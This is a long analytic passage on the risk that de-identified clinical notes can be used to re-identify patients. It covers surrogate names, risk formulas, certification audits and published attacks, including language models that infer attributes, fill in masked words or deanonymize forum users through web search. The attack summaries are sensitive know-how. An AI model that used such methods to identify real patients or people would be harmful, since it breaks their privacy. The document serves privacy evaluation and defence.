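Language models can also use outside knowledge to identify people. Osborne and colleagues describe an experiment by Patsakis and Lykousas with short descriptions of 20 celebrities. GPT-3 identified the person in 72.6% of the original descriptions and in none after the researchers inserted consistent surrogates. With a better prompt, it identified 69.4% despite the surrogates. Ordinary patients are much less well known, but the result shows that the rest of the text can reveal who someone is even when every name is false.

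Surrogates did better in a more recent test of a different risk. Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, asked a language model to recover the original values from 100 chatbot queries. It recovered none from the versions with surrogates and 1.53% from those with placeholders. This shows that it's hard to work backwards from an invented value to the real one, which is unsurprising if the two are unrelated. The test didn't measure whether a model could spot a real name that the system had missed, and missed names were the only ones that the frequency attack by Maier and colleagues got right.

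### When an evaluator may discount a leak rate

If 5% of notes contain one leak each, multiplying that 5% by the reader's recall gives the share of all notes in which a reader would recognise the leak.

| Evidence used for the discount | Reader's recall | Notes with a recognised leak |
|---|---|---|
| No discount (placeholders) | 100% | 5% |
| Trained tagger, 2019 | 68% | 3.4% |
| Hostile readers, 2020 | 27% | 1.3% |
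| Readers in the 2013 pilot | About 10% | 0.5% |

An evaluator who applies the 2013 figure reports a tenth of the actual leak rate, while one who relies on the 2019 attack would report about two-thirds of it. Which reduction to use should depend on who will receive the notes. A reduction based on human readers is reasonable for a small group of approved researchers who work in a controlled environment, can't export the text and have no local knowledge of the patients. The system must also have high recall and produce surrogates that fit the text. Ideally, the evaluator would measure the reduction on the hospital's own output, because it depends on the surrogates as well as the readers.

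When notes are released publicly, anyone can train a tagger on them, so the 2019 result is the better guide. A future attacker with better tools may exceed even 68%, so it is safest to assume that a reader will recognise every leak.

The discount also should not be used in a check against Safe Harbor, which applies whether or not a reader would notice the leak. Expert Determination depends on risk, so an expert could take hiding into account. The evaluator should still report the leak rate with and without the discount, so that the expert can apply a different assumption about the recipients.

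## Estimating re-identification risk for a release decision

A leak that a reader recognises doesn't always identify the patient. Someone who learns that a patient is called Smith still has to work out which Smith. Expert Determination depends on the probability that a recipient identifies the patient, so an expert has to combine the leak rate with what recipients are likely to do and what else they know.

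### k-anonymity and the chance of a correct match

Statisticians first worked out the last step, linking a set of details to a person, for tabular data. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least k records. A reader who knows a patient's quasi-identifiers, and knows that the patient is in the table, can then only guess among at least k records, so the probability of a correct match is at most 1/k.

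The seven patients below are invented. Before release, the hospital replaces exact ages with ten-year bands and towns with the county.

| Patient | Exact details | Records that share them | Generalised details | Records that share them | Match probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman, 67, Millbrook | 1 | Woman, 60–69, Lake County | 4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Woman, 64, Millbrook | 1 | Woman, 60–69, Lake County | 4 | 1/4 |
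| 3 | Woman, 61, Fairview | 1 | Woman, 60–69, Lake County | 4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | Woman, 66, Fairview | 1 | Woman, 60–69, Lake County | 4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Man, 42, Fairview | 1 | Man, 40–49, Lake County | 3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | Man, 45, Millbrook | 1 | Man, 40–49, Lake County | 3 | 1/3 |
| 7 | Man, 48, Fairview | 1 | Man, 40–49, Lake County | 3 | 1/3 |

With exact details, k is 1 and a reader can match everyone. With generalised details, the smallest group has three records, so the table is 3-anonymous. The highest match probability is then 1/3, and the average is 2/7 (0.29).

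Both figures depend on what the reader knows. If patient 1 has Erdheim-Chester disease and the reader knows this, k falls back to 1 for that patient. If the reader doesn't know whether patient 1 was ever in this hospital, the relevant group is every woman in her sixties in the county. With 2,000 such women, the match probability is 1/2,000.

Finding k is harder for notes. Ford and colleagues argue that nobody can quantify this risk for free text in the same way, because the details vary from document to document and remain unknown until someone reads the text or a program turns it into structured data. One of their examples is a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, a detail that no list of quasi-identifiers would include. An expert can calculate k for age, sex and town, but has to read a sample of notes to find out what else they reveal.

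### From an attempt to an identified patient

A recipient identifies a patient through a leak only if four things happen, so the risk is a product:

Risk = P(attempt) × P(leak) × P(recognition) × P(match)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. P(attempt) is the chance that someone tries to identify patients. P(leak) is the chance that a patient's text still contains an identifier. This is the leak rate per patient, not one minus recall. P(recognition) is the chance that the reader can tell the leaked identifier from the surrogates, and P(match) is the chance that the identifier leads to the right person.

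The last step can fail even when the identifier looks revealing. *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register*, a study of mental health records in London, gives reasons from earlier work by El Emam and colleagues: the identifier might also fit another patient, it might be wrong, or the reader might be unable to check it.

Suppose a hospital releases one note for each of 10,000 patients, with identifiers replaced by surrogates, and 2% of the notes contain a leaked surname. Each leaked surname, combined with the other details in the note, fits five people. The table compares releasing the notes to an approved research group with releasing them publicly. The recognition rates come from the 2020 results for human readers and the 2019 results for a trained tagger, and the attempt probabilities are assumptions.

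| Step | Approved researchers | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts it | 0.10 | 1 |
| The patient's note has a leak | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The reader recognises the leak | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| The leak leads to the right person | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Risk per patient | 0.00011 | 0.0027 |
| Expected number identified, of 10,000 | 1 | 27 |

Releasing the same text publicly is 25 times as risky as sharing it with the approved researchers. The expected figure of one patient identified by the approved researchers is misleading because it averages a 90% chance that nobody tries and a 10% chance of an attempt that identifies about 11 people. An expert should therefore also report the risk if someone makes an attempt, which doesn't depend on a guess about anyone's motives.

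Errors in the inputs multiply too. If the attempt probability could be from 0.05 to 0.3, the leak rate from 0.01 to 0.03, recognition from 0.1 to 0.68 and the match probability from 0.1 to 1, the highest possible product is more than 1,000 times the lowest. The inputs are unlikely to be all high or all low, but a single figure such as 0.00011 is still far more precise than the evidence supports.

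### The framework of Scaiano and colleagues

Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, expressed this chain as formulas for clinical text. They assume each document belongs to a different patient and replace the match step with two rules. One leaked direct identifier is enough to identify the patient. Quasi-identifiers identify the patient only if at least two leak in the same document.

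One leaked direct identifier is enough to re-identify a patient, so the framework uses all-or-nothing recall, the share of documents in which the system found every instance of a given identifier type. Scaiano and colleagues ran a rule-based tool on the 2006 i2b2 notes to show how this differs from standard recall.

| 2006 i2b2 notes | Record and other ID numbers | Names | All direct identifiers |
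|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recall | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| All-or-nothing recall | 60% | 36% | 19% |

The tool found four-fifths of the direct identifiers but left at least one in four-fifths of the documents.

For direct identifiers, the risk is the chance that a reader recognises at least one leak:

Direct risk = 1 − [1 − h·w₁(1 − r₁)] × [1 − h·w₂(1 − r₂)] × …

Each bracket covers one type of identifier, such as names. The share of documents containing that type is w, its all-or-nothing recall is r, and h is the chance that a reader recognises a leak among the surrogates. (The paper also describes h as the chance that a leak stays hidden, but the formulas only make sense with the first meaning.)

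For quasi-identifiers, let r be ordinary recall, m the average number of times each value appears in a document and n the average number of different values. The system catches every appearance of a value with probability rᵐ, so a reader recognises a leak of that value with probability p = h(1 − rᵐ). The risk is the chance that this happens to at least two of the n values:

Quasi-identifier risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

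Surrogates can't hide leaked identifiers if too many leak, so the framework applies h only when recall is at least 0.9 for a type of direct identifier, or at least 0.7 for quasi-identifiers. Below those levels, it assumes that a reader recognises every leak. The 0.7 threshold is the team's own judgement of what the hospital in their study would accept. The framework then multiplies both risks by the probability of a re-identification attempt, which is 1 for a public release.

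As an example, suppose every document contains names, with an all-or-nothing recall of 96%, and 30% of documents contain telephone numbers, with a recall of only 80%. Each document has six different quasi-identifier values that appear 1.5 times on average, and recall on them is 90%. Given an attempt, the formulas produce these risks:

| Chance that a reader recognises a leak | Direct risk | Quasi-identifier risk |
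|---|---|---|
| 10%, from the 2013 pilot | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| 27%, readers in 2020 | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| 68%, trained tagger in 2019 | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| 100%, placeholders | 9.8% | 21.5% |

Telephone numbers appear in fewer than a third of the documents but account for most of the direct risk, because their recall is too low to qualify for the discount. A rule that raised their recall to 98% would cut the direct risk in the first row from 6.4% to 0.5%. The quasi-identifier risk depends heavily on h because a reader has to recognise two leaks rather than one.

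#### Results on notes from Michigan

Scaiano and colleagues applied the framework to 120 documents from the University of Michigan Medical School. They drew 30 at random from a collection of more than 80 million, and 30 each from social work notes, progress notes, and histories and physical examinations. A rule-based system de-identified them without tuning.

| | Identifiers missed (1 − ordinary recall) | Estimated risk per patient |
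|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | 2.4% | 0.74% |
| Quasi-identifiers | 12.4% | 0.22% |

Both risks are lower than the miss rates, mainly because the estimate includes the discount for surrogates and the chance that nobody attempts an attack. Scaiano and colleagues used h = 0.1, from the 2013 pilot. If h were 27%, as for the 2020 readers, the direct risk would be up to about 2%. If it were 68%, as for the trained tagger, the risk would be up to about 5%. Scaiano and colleagues don't state in the article which attempt probability they used, so a reader can't tell how much of the low risk comes from the text and how much from assumptions about the recipient.

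They judged both risks acceptable. For direct identifiers, they compared the Michigan notes with a hypothetical system that has 95% all-or-nothing recall on every type, tested on 220 documents that each contain every type. They simulated the uncertainty in each input and required the upper end of the 95% interval for the Michigan notes to be no higher than the upper end for the hypothetical system. This standard is lenient, because with four types of direct identifier (names, ID numbers, telephone numbers and street names), the hypothetical system would leave at least one identifier in 18.5% of documents.

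The 0.2 limit for quasi-identifiers comes from a rule that every group in a table should contain at least five people, which caps the match probability for a record at 1/5. Scaiano and colleagues instead applied the limit to the average chance of re-identification across all patients. Under the framework's assumptions, a data set at that limit would expose 2,000 of every 10,000 patients. The Michigan result was far below the limit, but another hospital could meet it with a much worse system.

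#### Which way the assumptions err

Some of the assumptions overstate the risk. A leaked "James" doesn't identify anyone by itself, and a system that recognises one mention of a date will often recognise the others. On the i2b2 notes, the formula predicted that 46.7% of documents would leak two or more quasi-identifiers, but 37.0% did.

Other assumptions understate the risk. The framework assumes one document per patient, but few hospitals hold only one. If each Michigan patient had 20 documents with independent leaks, the direct risk of 0.74% could grow to about 14%. The framework also assumes that text outside the annotated identifiers reveals nothing. It would assign no risk to "retired superintendent of the Millbrook schools" if the annotators had left the phrase unmarked. Scaiano and colleagues acknowledge that a single quasi-identifier may be enough to identify someone with a very rare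 disease.

The framework is therefore most useful for comparing systems and finding which type of identifier contributes most to the risk. Its absolute figures are less reliable. Its authors also had a commercial interest in the subject, since three worked for Privacy Analytics, which develops de-identification software, and a fourth founded the company.

### Numerical thresholds and their origins

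US law requires a "very small" risk, and HHS sets no number for it. Experts have mostly borrowed numbers from rules about the smallest group that an agency may publish in a table. Scaiano and colleagues list several:

| Smallest group | Highest match probability | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | Some data custodians |
| 5 | 0.20 | The most common rule |
| 11 | 0.09 | Public release of US data |
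| 20 | 0.05 | Public release of US and Canadian patient data |

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada adopted the 0.09 limit (1/11, rounded down) for clinical trial reports that drug companies submit for publication. The EMA's more recent *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), which cover both agencies, state the requirement in words, as a "low or very low risk of re-identification". The EMA has since revised its main guidance, according to its *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025), so a company that plans to rely on 0.09 should check the current text. The limit was written for trial reports and has no legal force for a hospital that releases its own notes.

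Papers and vendors' material often use a different number, 95%, to describe how well a system finds identifiers. Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer (2018), in *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives*, call 95% accuracy a "rule of thumb" and cite papers about the i2b2 shared tasks, not a law or a study of risk. Kocaman, Ul Haq and Talby (2023), all from the vendor John Snow Labs, cite the same group of papers in *Beyond Accuracy* for the view that an F1 above 95% matches manual de-identification, but add that a high F1 is not sufficient for real notes. Scaiano and colleagues took their 95% from Ferrández and colleagues, who had recommended it as a minimum recall for direct identifiers.

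The three 95% figures are for accuracy, F1 and recall, which can differ widely for the same system, and none is a probability of re-identification.

### The audit at the University of California, San Francisco

UCSF used both US tests to certify its notes, applying Expert Determination to dates and Safe Harbor to every other category. *A certified de-identification system for all clinical text documents* (Radhakrishnan, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) describes how ArcherHall, a data forensics company, carried out the audit.

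ArcherHall searched a random batch of two million notes that Philter had processed for more than 70 million identifiers from UCSF's own patient databases. Its staff checked the hits by hand and gave the developers a list of the real ones. The developers changed Philter, and ArcherHall repeated the search on a new batch. The number of identifiers fell from 3,900 in an early batch to 848, then 380, then 112, and finally to none apart from dates.

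Much of the improvement came from giving Philter each patient's details from the hospital's records. It could then remove surnames that are also ordinary words, such as Long or Field. The last change removed the names of towns with fewer than 30,000 people.

By the 3/n rule, finding no leaks in the final two million notes gives an upper bound of 1.5 leaking notes per million, or about 200 in the whole release of 130 million. No manual review could produce such a low bound. But the bound covers only leaks that the search could find. Philter's list of patient details came from one of the databases that ArcherHall used, so both could miss a misspelt surname or a neighbour's name that was absent from those databases. The search would also not flag a patient who could be recognised from a newspaper story.

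Philter moves all of a patient's dates back by the same random number of days, between 1 and 365. ArcherHall estimated that fewer than 0.025% of patients (up to about 690 people) were at risk, after considering public information, including social media posts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't show how ArcherHall calculated the percentage, and "at risk" could mean anything from a possible match to a certain one.

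A recipient who knows one real date can undo the shift. If a newspaper reports that Maria Delgado entered hospital on 14 March and the note gives 2 January, every other date in her record is also 71 days too early. Without a known date, days of the week can still narrow down the shift. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* reports that staff wrote 91.4% of the Antwerp hospital's notes between Monday and Friday. If a patient's shifted visits never fall on a Tuesday or Wednesday, those days probably correspond to the real weekend. That reduces 365 possible shifts to about 52, and public holidays may rule out more.

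The paper therefore recommends shifts of more than a year in either direction. Some certified data sets use much shorter shifts. *Decoding the hallmarks of GLP-1RA weight-loss super-responders* used records whose dates were shifted back by 1 to 31 days under an expert determination. By the same reasoning, that range would leave only four or five candidates. The determination also relied on other protections, such as two-digit ZIP codes and an upper limit on the ages shown.

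UCSF's certificate covers one version of Philter and about 150 note types, and the hospital has to renew it every two years. ArcherHall's reviewer is one of the paper's authors, so the paper isn't an independent account of the audit. The notes are not public. More than 600 UCSF researchers have access to them, after completing privacy and security training, getting approval from their project head and signing an acknowledgement of liability.

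### How access controls and contracts enter the estimate

Conditions like UCSF's mainly reduce the probability of a re-identification attempt. They don't change the text, so they don't affect the probability of a leak. Scaiano and colleagues estimate the probability of an attempt with checklists that cover the recipient's security and privacy practices, the contract, and the recipient's motives and technical and financial capacity. This estimate is subjective, so they enter it as a range with a most likely value.

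Technical controls can also lower the chance of a match. Ford and colleagues compare the UK's secure data environments to a reference library, where approved researchers can work with the data but can't take it away. The environment can block researchers from importing a voter list or another file with names, and staff check results before releasing them. This makes large-scale matching very difficult. These controls don't stop a researcher from recognising a neighbour while reading, because that requires neither an outside file nor a deliberate attempt.

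An estimate that includes these controls is valid only while they remain in place. One consequence is that the patient records behind *Semaglutide use linked to lower COVID-19 and influenza severity* can't be shared, because the expert determination doesn't allow it.

Ford and colleagues adapted the Scaiano framework to secure environments. They multiply three probabilities: that an identifier leaks, that an attacker recognises it, and that an attacker gets access. They derive the first from recall of 97% to 99%, estimate that the other two are close to zero, and conclude that the overall risk is too.

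The conclusion is plausible for a well-run environment, but two of the inputs are too low. At 97% to 99% recall, a note with 16 identifiers has a 15% to 39% chance of at least one leak if misses are independent, whereas the estimate assumes 1% to 3%. The near-zero recognition rate comes from two early studies, including the 2013 pilot, but later attackers picked out 27% and 68% of leaks. Almost all the protection in the estimate therefore comes from access controls, so the same calculation would not support a public release.

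#### The recipient's means in EU law

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had sent comments from shareholders and creditors to a consultancy under code numbers, and kept the key that linked the codes to names. The court held that such data remain personal data for the sender, who has the key, but are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the people concerned.

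Which means of re-identifying someone are reasonably likely to be used depends on the circumstances, according to Bird & Bird's *EDPB reconsiders anonymisation and pseudonymisation after SRB*. The court gave no probability in its SRB ruling, and organisations the EDPB consulted afterwards asked it for clearer metrics.

A legal ban on re-identification can lower the estimated risk of releasing data to a recipient. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* explains that the EDPB assumes people obey the law unless there is enough evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. Such evidence includes weak enforcement, gains that outweigh the costs, and earlier breaches in comparable situations. An expert can use the same evidence to estimate the probability of a re-identification attempt.

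The ruling is less helpful for notes with leaked identifiers, because a reader who finds "Maria Delgado" and a telephone number in a note doesn't need the kind of key that the consultancy lacked.

### Whether anyone has identified patients from clinical text

Ford and colleagues found no known case of a patient identified from de-identified clinical text. They cite a 2011 review by El Emam and colleagues that found only six published attacks on health data, none of which involved clinical text. Most of the data in that review had not been de-identified to existing standards. The one attack on health data that had been de-identified to a standard succeeded for 0.013% of records, or about one in 7,700.

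They also know of no re-identification from MIMIC-III, which many researchers have used for years, or from shared health data in the UK. One author works for Akrivia Health, a data company that the review presents as an example of good practice.

The 2011 count is out of date because Sweeney's newspaper study in Washington State and the later tests in Maine and Vermont matched many more people. In Maine, 8 of 244 people (3.3%) were matched after the researchers had reduced the data to the Safe Harbor standard, about 250 times the rate in the earlier attack. The two rates measure different things, because everyone in the Maine test had been in the news, but they show how much the result depends on what the attacker knows. All these attacks used structured data.

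The absence of reported re-identifications is stronger evidence that few have occurred when each case is more likely to become public. If half of all cases became public, four cases would all go unreported only about 6% of the time, so a lack of reports would be good evidence that there had been very few. If only one case in 100 became public, 100 cases would all go unreported 37% of the time, and a lack of reports would be good evidence only that there had been fewer than about 300.

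The true figure is probably closer to the second. Someone who looks up a former partner in the data has good reason to hide it, and the partner may never find out. Approved researchers are best placed to test whether patients can be identified, but they usually have to promise not to try. A secure environment can log an attempt to import a file of names, but it can't detect when someone recognizes a patient while reading.

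Ford and colleagues also cite a study of more than 90 million US health records that were leaked or hacked between 2019 and 2021, which found no instance of re-identification or harm to a patient. This provides little evidence about the risk from de-identified notes, because most of those records came from internal hospital servers or emails rather than anonymised research databases. If a stolen file already contains patients' names, the thief doesn't need to re-identify them.

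The lack of reports is reasonable evidence that large-scale re-identification from controlled collections of notes is rare, since a mass disclosure would be hard to hide. It's much weaker evidence about individual patients, and it doesn't let us quantify any step in the chain.

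## Testing by attempted re-identification

A hospital can test its de-identified notes by asking people, or a program, to try to identify the patients and counting how often they succeed. Mozes and Kleinberg (2021), in *No Intruder, no Validity*, argue that every method of anonymising text needs such a test, because a system can remove nearly everything it should and still leave one detail that identifies the person. In one of their examples, a system masks a politician's name, country, office and dates but leaves the nickname "Iron Lady", which points to Margaret Thatcher. *Textwash* (2022) makes the same point about software that scores well on technical measures.

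A better annotation scheme would have caught that nickname, but some notes identify a patient even after every listed identifier is removed. Suppose a system removes everything Safe Harbor clearly requires from the note about Maria Delgado. The remaining text still describes a 67-year-old retired school superintendent with Erdheim-Chester disease. Recall is 100%, yet many people in Millbrook would know who she is. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) calls such rare phrases implicit quasi-identifiers.

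An attack that correctly identifies patients shows that the notes are unsafe against anyone with the same resources. A failed attack is less conclusive, because another attacker with more time, better software or local knowledge might still succeed.

### Human intruders

Mozes and Kleinberg base their proposal on the motivated intruder test, which the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells organisations to use. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know the person they are trying to identify. The ICO now lists AI chatbots among the intruder's likely tools. Mozes and Kleinberg mainly measure the share of attempts that succeed. They suggest recruiting intruders on crowdsourcing websites, but a hospital could hardly show real notes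 to strangers before knowing whether the notes are safe to share.

Mozes and Kleinberg exclude intruders with privileged knowledge, such as a doctor who knows that only one patient has a certain condition. The ICO tells organisations to consider what relatives, colleagues and estranged partners might already know. The ICO's approach suits clinical notes better, since an acquaintance has a reason to look and already knows something about the patient. The ICO does not count a lucky guess as identification, so a test has to record how confident the intruders were, and someone has to check their answers.

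*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) describes a re-identification test on the report of an eye-drop trial. One company anonymised the report to meet the 0.09 risk limit, and a team from another company tried to identify the 500 US participants. The team found six possible matches, two through social media and four through death records, and rated its confidence in each as 1 or 2 out of 5. The work took 145 hours, or about 24 hours per possible match.

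Even if all six were right, the intruders would have identified only 1.2% of the participants. Branson and colleagues conclude that this kind of anonymisation can protect patients adequately. But 145 hours is about 17 minutes per participant, and the UK statistical guidance they cite suggests a few hours per record. The participants also had a common operation, so the result may not apply to people with rare diseases. Employees of the trial's sponsor and of the company that anonymised the report helped write the paper.

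Nobody verified the six matches, because the sponsor doesn't know the participants' names. In earlier studies that Branson and colleagues list, between 10% and 61% of claimed matches proved correct. The 23% listed for Sweeney's newspaper study includes the 27 people the journalist didn't reach as wrong matches. Evaluators should report unverified matches separately instead of counting them as wrong.

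### A trained matcher at Weill Cornell

A program can try to re-identify the patients in thousands of notes in the time a person needs for one. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) built an early program of this kind in *DIRI* and tested it on notes about heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine.

The program received de-identified notes and a database of patient profiles, which could include each patient's record number, date of birth, sex, race and address. One neural network converted each note into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each profile. For each note, the program multiplied the note's list with each profile's list item by item, added up the results and chose the profile with the highest total. Morris and colleagues trained the program on notes that had gone through the same de-identification tool as the test notes, so it could learn what that tool tended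 to leave behind.

They compared Philter, a ClinicalBERT tagger and a neural tagger developed for Dutch records, gradually increasing the share of text that each tool masked. With almost nothing masked, the program matched about 90% of notes to the right patient. When ClinicalBERT masked 5% of the text, the program matched about 40%. At the heaviest masking, which covered over 20% of the text, it still matched 9%.

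A random choice among several thousand profiles would be right less than 0.1% of the time, so the masked notes still contained usable information. But 9% is a poor estimate of the risk in an ordinary release, because the notes tested were unusually rich in identifying details before masking. When Morris and colleagues used the first note for each patient, the program was only 5% accurate. They then selected notes that contained as many of the profile details as possible and gave the program more of each note, which raised accuracy in training to 90%.

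The attacker also had an unusually good database, with every patient's record number and exact date of birth. Someone inside the hospital might have that information, but few outsiders would. The pool of candidates was small as well. In one case, the program identified a patient by age, sex and city because nobody else in the database shared all three, though many other residents of the city probably did.

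The 9% also combines two problems that need different remedies. About half of the program's correct matches on heavily masked notes depended on quasi-identifiers. Some of the others may have depended on direct identifiers that the tool had missed. A better tagger would catch those, but it would not remove quasi-identifiers that it had not been trained to remove.

The program also failed on easy cases. Where the tools had masked little text, it matched 10% to 30% of notes to the wrong patient. About half of those notes still contained details such as a record number, address or date of birth, which a person with the same database could have looked up. So a note that the program failed to match was not necessarily safe.

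Morris and colleagues suggest using the method to decide how much text to mask. A hospital could increase the masking until the program matches fewer than 1% of notes. This would be a useful check on a particular tool, but the 1% would apply only to that program and database. A patient ranked second among several thousand would also count as protected, even though a reader could easily check two names.

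### Predicting patients' details from scrubbed notes

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the attack into two steps. The first is attribute inference, or working out details about the patient from the text. The second is identification, or using those details to find the person. Inferring that a patient is a woman from Brooklyn narrows the search but leaves many candidates.

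The team collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and de-identified them with Philter. They then trained a small language model to predict six attributes from the scrubbed text.

| Attribute | Possible values | Must Safe Harbor remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | No |
| Year of the note | 10 | No |
| Month of the note | 12 | Yes |
| Borough, or outside the city | 6 | Yes |
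| Income of the area, above or below the median | 2 | Not listed |
| Public or private insurance | 2 | Not listed |

The model predicted every attribute better than chance. It predicted the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, which is unsurprising because Safe Harbor allows words such as "woman" and "pregnant" to remain.

For identification, the attacker looked up the predicted attributes in a patient database and picked one of the matching people at random:

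P(identified) = P(the patient is in the matching group) × 1 / size of the group

If the group includes the right patient 10% of the time and contains 50 people, the attacker succeeds 0.2% of the time. Accepting the two or three most likely boroughs instead of one makes the group more likely to include the patient, but also makes it larger. Jiang and colleagues tried every such combination, and the best identified 0.34% of patients. Guessing the most common values identified at most 0.0091%, so the notes made the attack about 37 times as successful.

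#### The assumed patient database

The attack assumes that the attacker has a list of all the patients with their six attributes. Jiang and colleagues point out that voter lists are public and that criminals steal health data. But a voter list doesn't show when someone visited a hospital or what insurance they had, so the assumed list is closer to the hospital's own registration records.

They also suggest that having only part of the list would make the attack harder, but on average it might make little difference. A list of a random half of the patients would omit the right person half the time, but the matching groups would also be half as large, so the effects would roughly cancel out. Adding people who were never patients would matter much more. If each matching group had ten times as many people, the identification rate would fall by a factor of ten.

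The size of the pool therefore affects the result as much as the notes do. An attacker who guesses the most common values will correctly identify about one person per pool, so a rate of 0.0091% suggests a pool of roughly 11,000 people. That is close to the roughly 17,000 patients in the test set and far below the full 170,283. With the full set as the pool, the 0.34% rate would probably have been closer to 0.03%.

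This also undermines the paper's national estimate. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to 278 million urban US residents and conclude that more than 800,000 people would be exposed. But the six attributes have only 5,760 possible combinations. If 1,000 people share a combination, an attacker who picks among them at random for each person's note will be right about once in total. With a single national list, the attack could identify at most about 5,760 people on average, even if it predicted every attribute perfectly. To reach 800,000, the attacker would need a separate list for each hospital-sized group of patients.

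#### Clinical content or missed identifiers

Jiang and colleagues argue that most of the risk comes from clinical and other content that Safe Harbor allows. Their main evidence is how well the model predicted a patient's borough from different versions of the notes. They measured this by AUC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a model that ranks every case correctly.

| Text given to the model | AUC for borough |
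|---|---|
| None | 50.00% |
| Diagnosis only | 58.57% |
| De-identified note | 78.35% |
| Original note | 82.78% |

The diagnosis alone gives a little information about where a patient lives, and no de-identification system could remove it without spoiling the note for research. The increase from 58.57% to 78.35% is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to harmless-looking details such as hobbies, but Philter may also have left in the names of local clinics or streets. They report no check for such leaks in their main text. To tell which explanation is right, reviewers could remove the remaining identifiers from a sample of notes by hand and run the prediction again. If the AUC stayed near 78%, the permitted content would be responsible, but if it fell towards 59%, better de-identification would solve much of the problem.

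Removing identifiers can also protect patients more than the small difference between the last two rows suggests. Deleting a patient's name makes them much harder to identify but hardly affects predictions of their borough. The table measures attribute inference, so it can't be used to work out what share of the identification risk comes from each kind of content.

#### Why the UCSF audit found something different

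The audit at UCSF found no identifiers except shifted dates in two million notes, while Jiang and colleagues could identify some patients from scrubbed notes. Both hospitals used Philter-based systems, but the results don't conflict because the studies tested different things. The auditors searched for names, numbers and other details already in UCSF's databases, while Jiang and colleagues measured what a model could infer from all the remaining text. The auditors' search would miss "retired superintendent", but the phrase would still help a model guess the patient's age and income.

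The software also differed. UCSF had given its version each patient's details from the hospital's records, whereas Jiang and colleagues used the filter Norgeot and colleagues had published. The NYU notes may therefore contain names that UCSF's version would have removed, and UCSF's clean result may not hold at another hospital.

### Filling in the masked words

In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) tried to recover the masked words. Their program searches background documents for relevant passages, and a language model uses these to guess what each mask replaced. A second program then ranks a list of candidate names for the person described.

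They tested this on Wikipedia biographies, European court judgments and 298 synthetic clinical notes about 85 invented patients. They also varied what the attacker knew. The table shows the results for the clinical notes with the smaller of their two language models.

| Background documents | Masked items recovered exactly | Right patient among the top ten names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 62.4% |
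| Structured patient records | 18.9% | 62.1% |
| Those records and the other original notes | 42.3% | 77.9% |
| All of these and the original of the note itself | 90.9% | 98.7% |

An attacker in the last row already has the original note, so de-identification has little left to protect. The third row is more relevant to hospitals because staff may have read a patient's other notes, and an earlier release may have included some of those notes with less information removed. Access to such notes more than doubled the share of masked items that the program recovered.

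A program can narrow down who the patient is without recovering most of the masked words exactly. With the original note available, a much larger model recovered only 30.2% of the items exactly, but the ranking program still put the right patient in the top ten for 97.0% of notes. Before the program had filled in anything, the right patient was already in the top ten for 57.0% of notes, compared with about 12% by chance.

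That 57.0% is weak evidence about real patients. Charpentier and Lison suspect that the software used to produce the synthetic notes left patterns that helped the ranking program. The pool of 85 candidates was also tiny, and putting the right name in a list of ten does not identify the person. For the court judgments, with 127 candidates, recovering more words barely helped to name the person. The right name was in the top ten 28.3% of the time before any filling in and 29.1% when the attacker had the other judgments.

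### Language models that search the web

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues reported in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* how well large language models could identify the people behind online accounts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing the links, names and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each user's posts to a model that could search the web. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

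In a larger test, the attacker started with a LinkedIn profile and had to find the matching account among about 89,000. Language models summarised the posts, shortlisted similar accounts, chose one and gave the match a confidence score. When the team accepted only the highest-scoring matches, so that 99% were right, the method found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method that compared lists of attributes such as cities and job titles found 0.1%.

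#### What carries over to patients

None of this involved patient notes, but some of the findings probably apply to them. The attack worked on ordinary text, without a table of quasi-identifiers. People who had written more were much easier to find. In a test that matched users across film discussions in different parts of Reddit, the method found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A patient with 20 notes is probably easier to identify than a patient with one.

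A larger candidate pool also protected people less than it would have if the attacker had guessed at random. Increasing the number of Hacker News candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 lowered the share of people found from 68.3% to 55.2%, with 90% of answers correct. In the attack by Jiang and colleagues, the same increase would have divided the identification rate by 89, because the attacker chose at random among people who shared a few broad attributes. A model that compares many specific details can often tell such people apart.

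The success rates themselves don't carry over. The forum users had described their own work in both places and had chosen to make their identities public. Clinicians write patients' notes, and most patients have probably published nothing that resembles them. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such unmatchable people on precision, the share of the attacker's answers that are right:

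Precision = mT / (mT + mW + (1 − m)F)

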